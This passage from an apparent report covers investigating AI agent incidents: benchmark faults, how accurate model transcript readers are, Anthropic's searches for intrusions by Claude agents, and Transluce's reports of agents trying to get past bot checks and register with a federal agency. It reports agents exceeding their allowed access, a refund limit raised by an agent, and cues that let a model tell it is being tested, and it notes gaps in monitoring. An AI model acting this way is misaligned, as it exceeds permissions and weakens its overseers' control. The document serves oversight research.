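Other teams have found agents receiving too little information or too much. Transluce raised scores on a hacking benchmark by 10 per cent just by installing missing software packages. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, log analysis revealed that one agent's prompt contained examples from the benchmark. The team discovered this only after running the agent, and removed the results. Dubois and colleagues mention a test of harmful behaviour whose error messages included a folder named "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. The tasks' pass and fail marks would not have revealed any of these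 faults.

### How reliable are the readers?

The τ-bench study is useful for judging readers because an Amazon team had independently checked the same 50 tasks by hand. The table compares the flags from that team and the two models with the labels from Kirgis and colleagues. Precision is the share of a reader's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the reader flagged.

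| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. The reference labels are uncertain too, since the two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also made their labels after the models did, which may have increased agreement between the two sets. Newer models might do better.

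Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. If a share p of cases has the fault, and a reader flags a share r of the faulty cases and a share f of the sound ones, then

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 faulty tasks and 9 of the 25 sound ones, so r = 0.96 and f = 0.36. Its precision was 73 per cent with half of the tasks faulty. At the same rates, it would have been under 3 per cent if only one task in a hundred had been faulty. A team looking for rare faults therefore needs a reader with far fewer false alarms, or enough people to check the flags.

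### Anthropic's search for intrusions

Before July 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. One of the four intrusions happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew of, and neither had detected anything.

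The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, started on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. To work quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to help, and the search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR's independent review, and it contained the fourth incident. Reading transcripts more accurately would not have caught that incident earlier, because the search never included the transcripts that contained it. A complete list of runs from the system that launches them would let a team check that a search has left nothing out.

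In the second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, the first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed only 1.9 per cent of the transcripts to Claude. This filtering makes such a large search practical, but Claude never reads an incident that the first scan misses. For example, a model that damaged only its own company's systems might leave no sign of internet access.

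The second search found all four known incidents again. This is some evidence that it worked, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47 per cent, and Anthropic knew about these incidents when it designed the search. A better test would be to hide artificial incidents of many kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Random sampling would not settle whether the search worked, because even if people read 3,000 of the transcripts that the first scan had rejected and found no incidents, up to 0.1 per cent of the rest (more than 470,000 transcripts) could still contain one.

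If Claude had wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts it read, people would have had to check about 920 false alarms alongside the four real incidents. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In a separate effort to find faulty training environments, Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

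A model reader can also adopt the agent's mistaken account of what happened, so a second reader without access to the agent's reasoning is a useful check.

### What outside investigators need

Investigators from outside a company start with less information than its own staff. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, identifies three kinds of information that would help them: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used.

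Transluce's *Incident Investigations* show what is possible with almost none of this. Between 23 September and 14 October 2026, the group published five reports about AI agents on the public internet, several of them based on traces left on urlquery, a public service for checking web addresses. One report describes two workflows in which agents used public web services to analyse a jazz recording for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. One workflow split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce could not identify the model or the operator in this report or in another on searches of historical newspapers.

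Another report did identify the models, which came from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI. During benchmark runs, they tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks designed to block bots, though Transluce did not establish that any succeeded. Public traces like these contain requests an agent sent, but not the instructions and tool results that led to them. An investigator can't tell from the requests alone whether an agent had been told to stay off such sites or could have known they were off limits.

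METR has much better access to the Claude incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The wider range of transcripts matters because Anthropic's own first selection was incomplete. In July, Anthropic also described plans to give METR "sampling access to the relevant models". This would let METR run the models from edited contexts, which the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not do.

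Full transcripts can't always be public. Anthropic at first released a full transcript only for the Mythos 5 incident, to protect the organisations involved in the others. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

An outsider investigating the refund case with only the project's public history would find that the agent had raised the refund limit eight steps after a colleague lowered it. They would need the stored request from step 19 to discover that the agent never received the lower figure. To find out whether this affected the agent's decision, they would also need a copy of the files and harness as they were at that step, and access to the same model.
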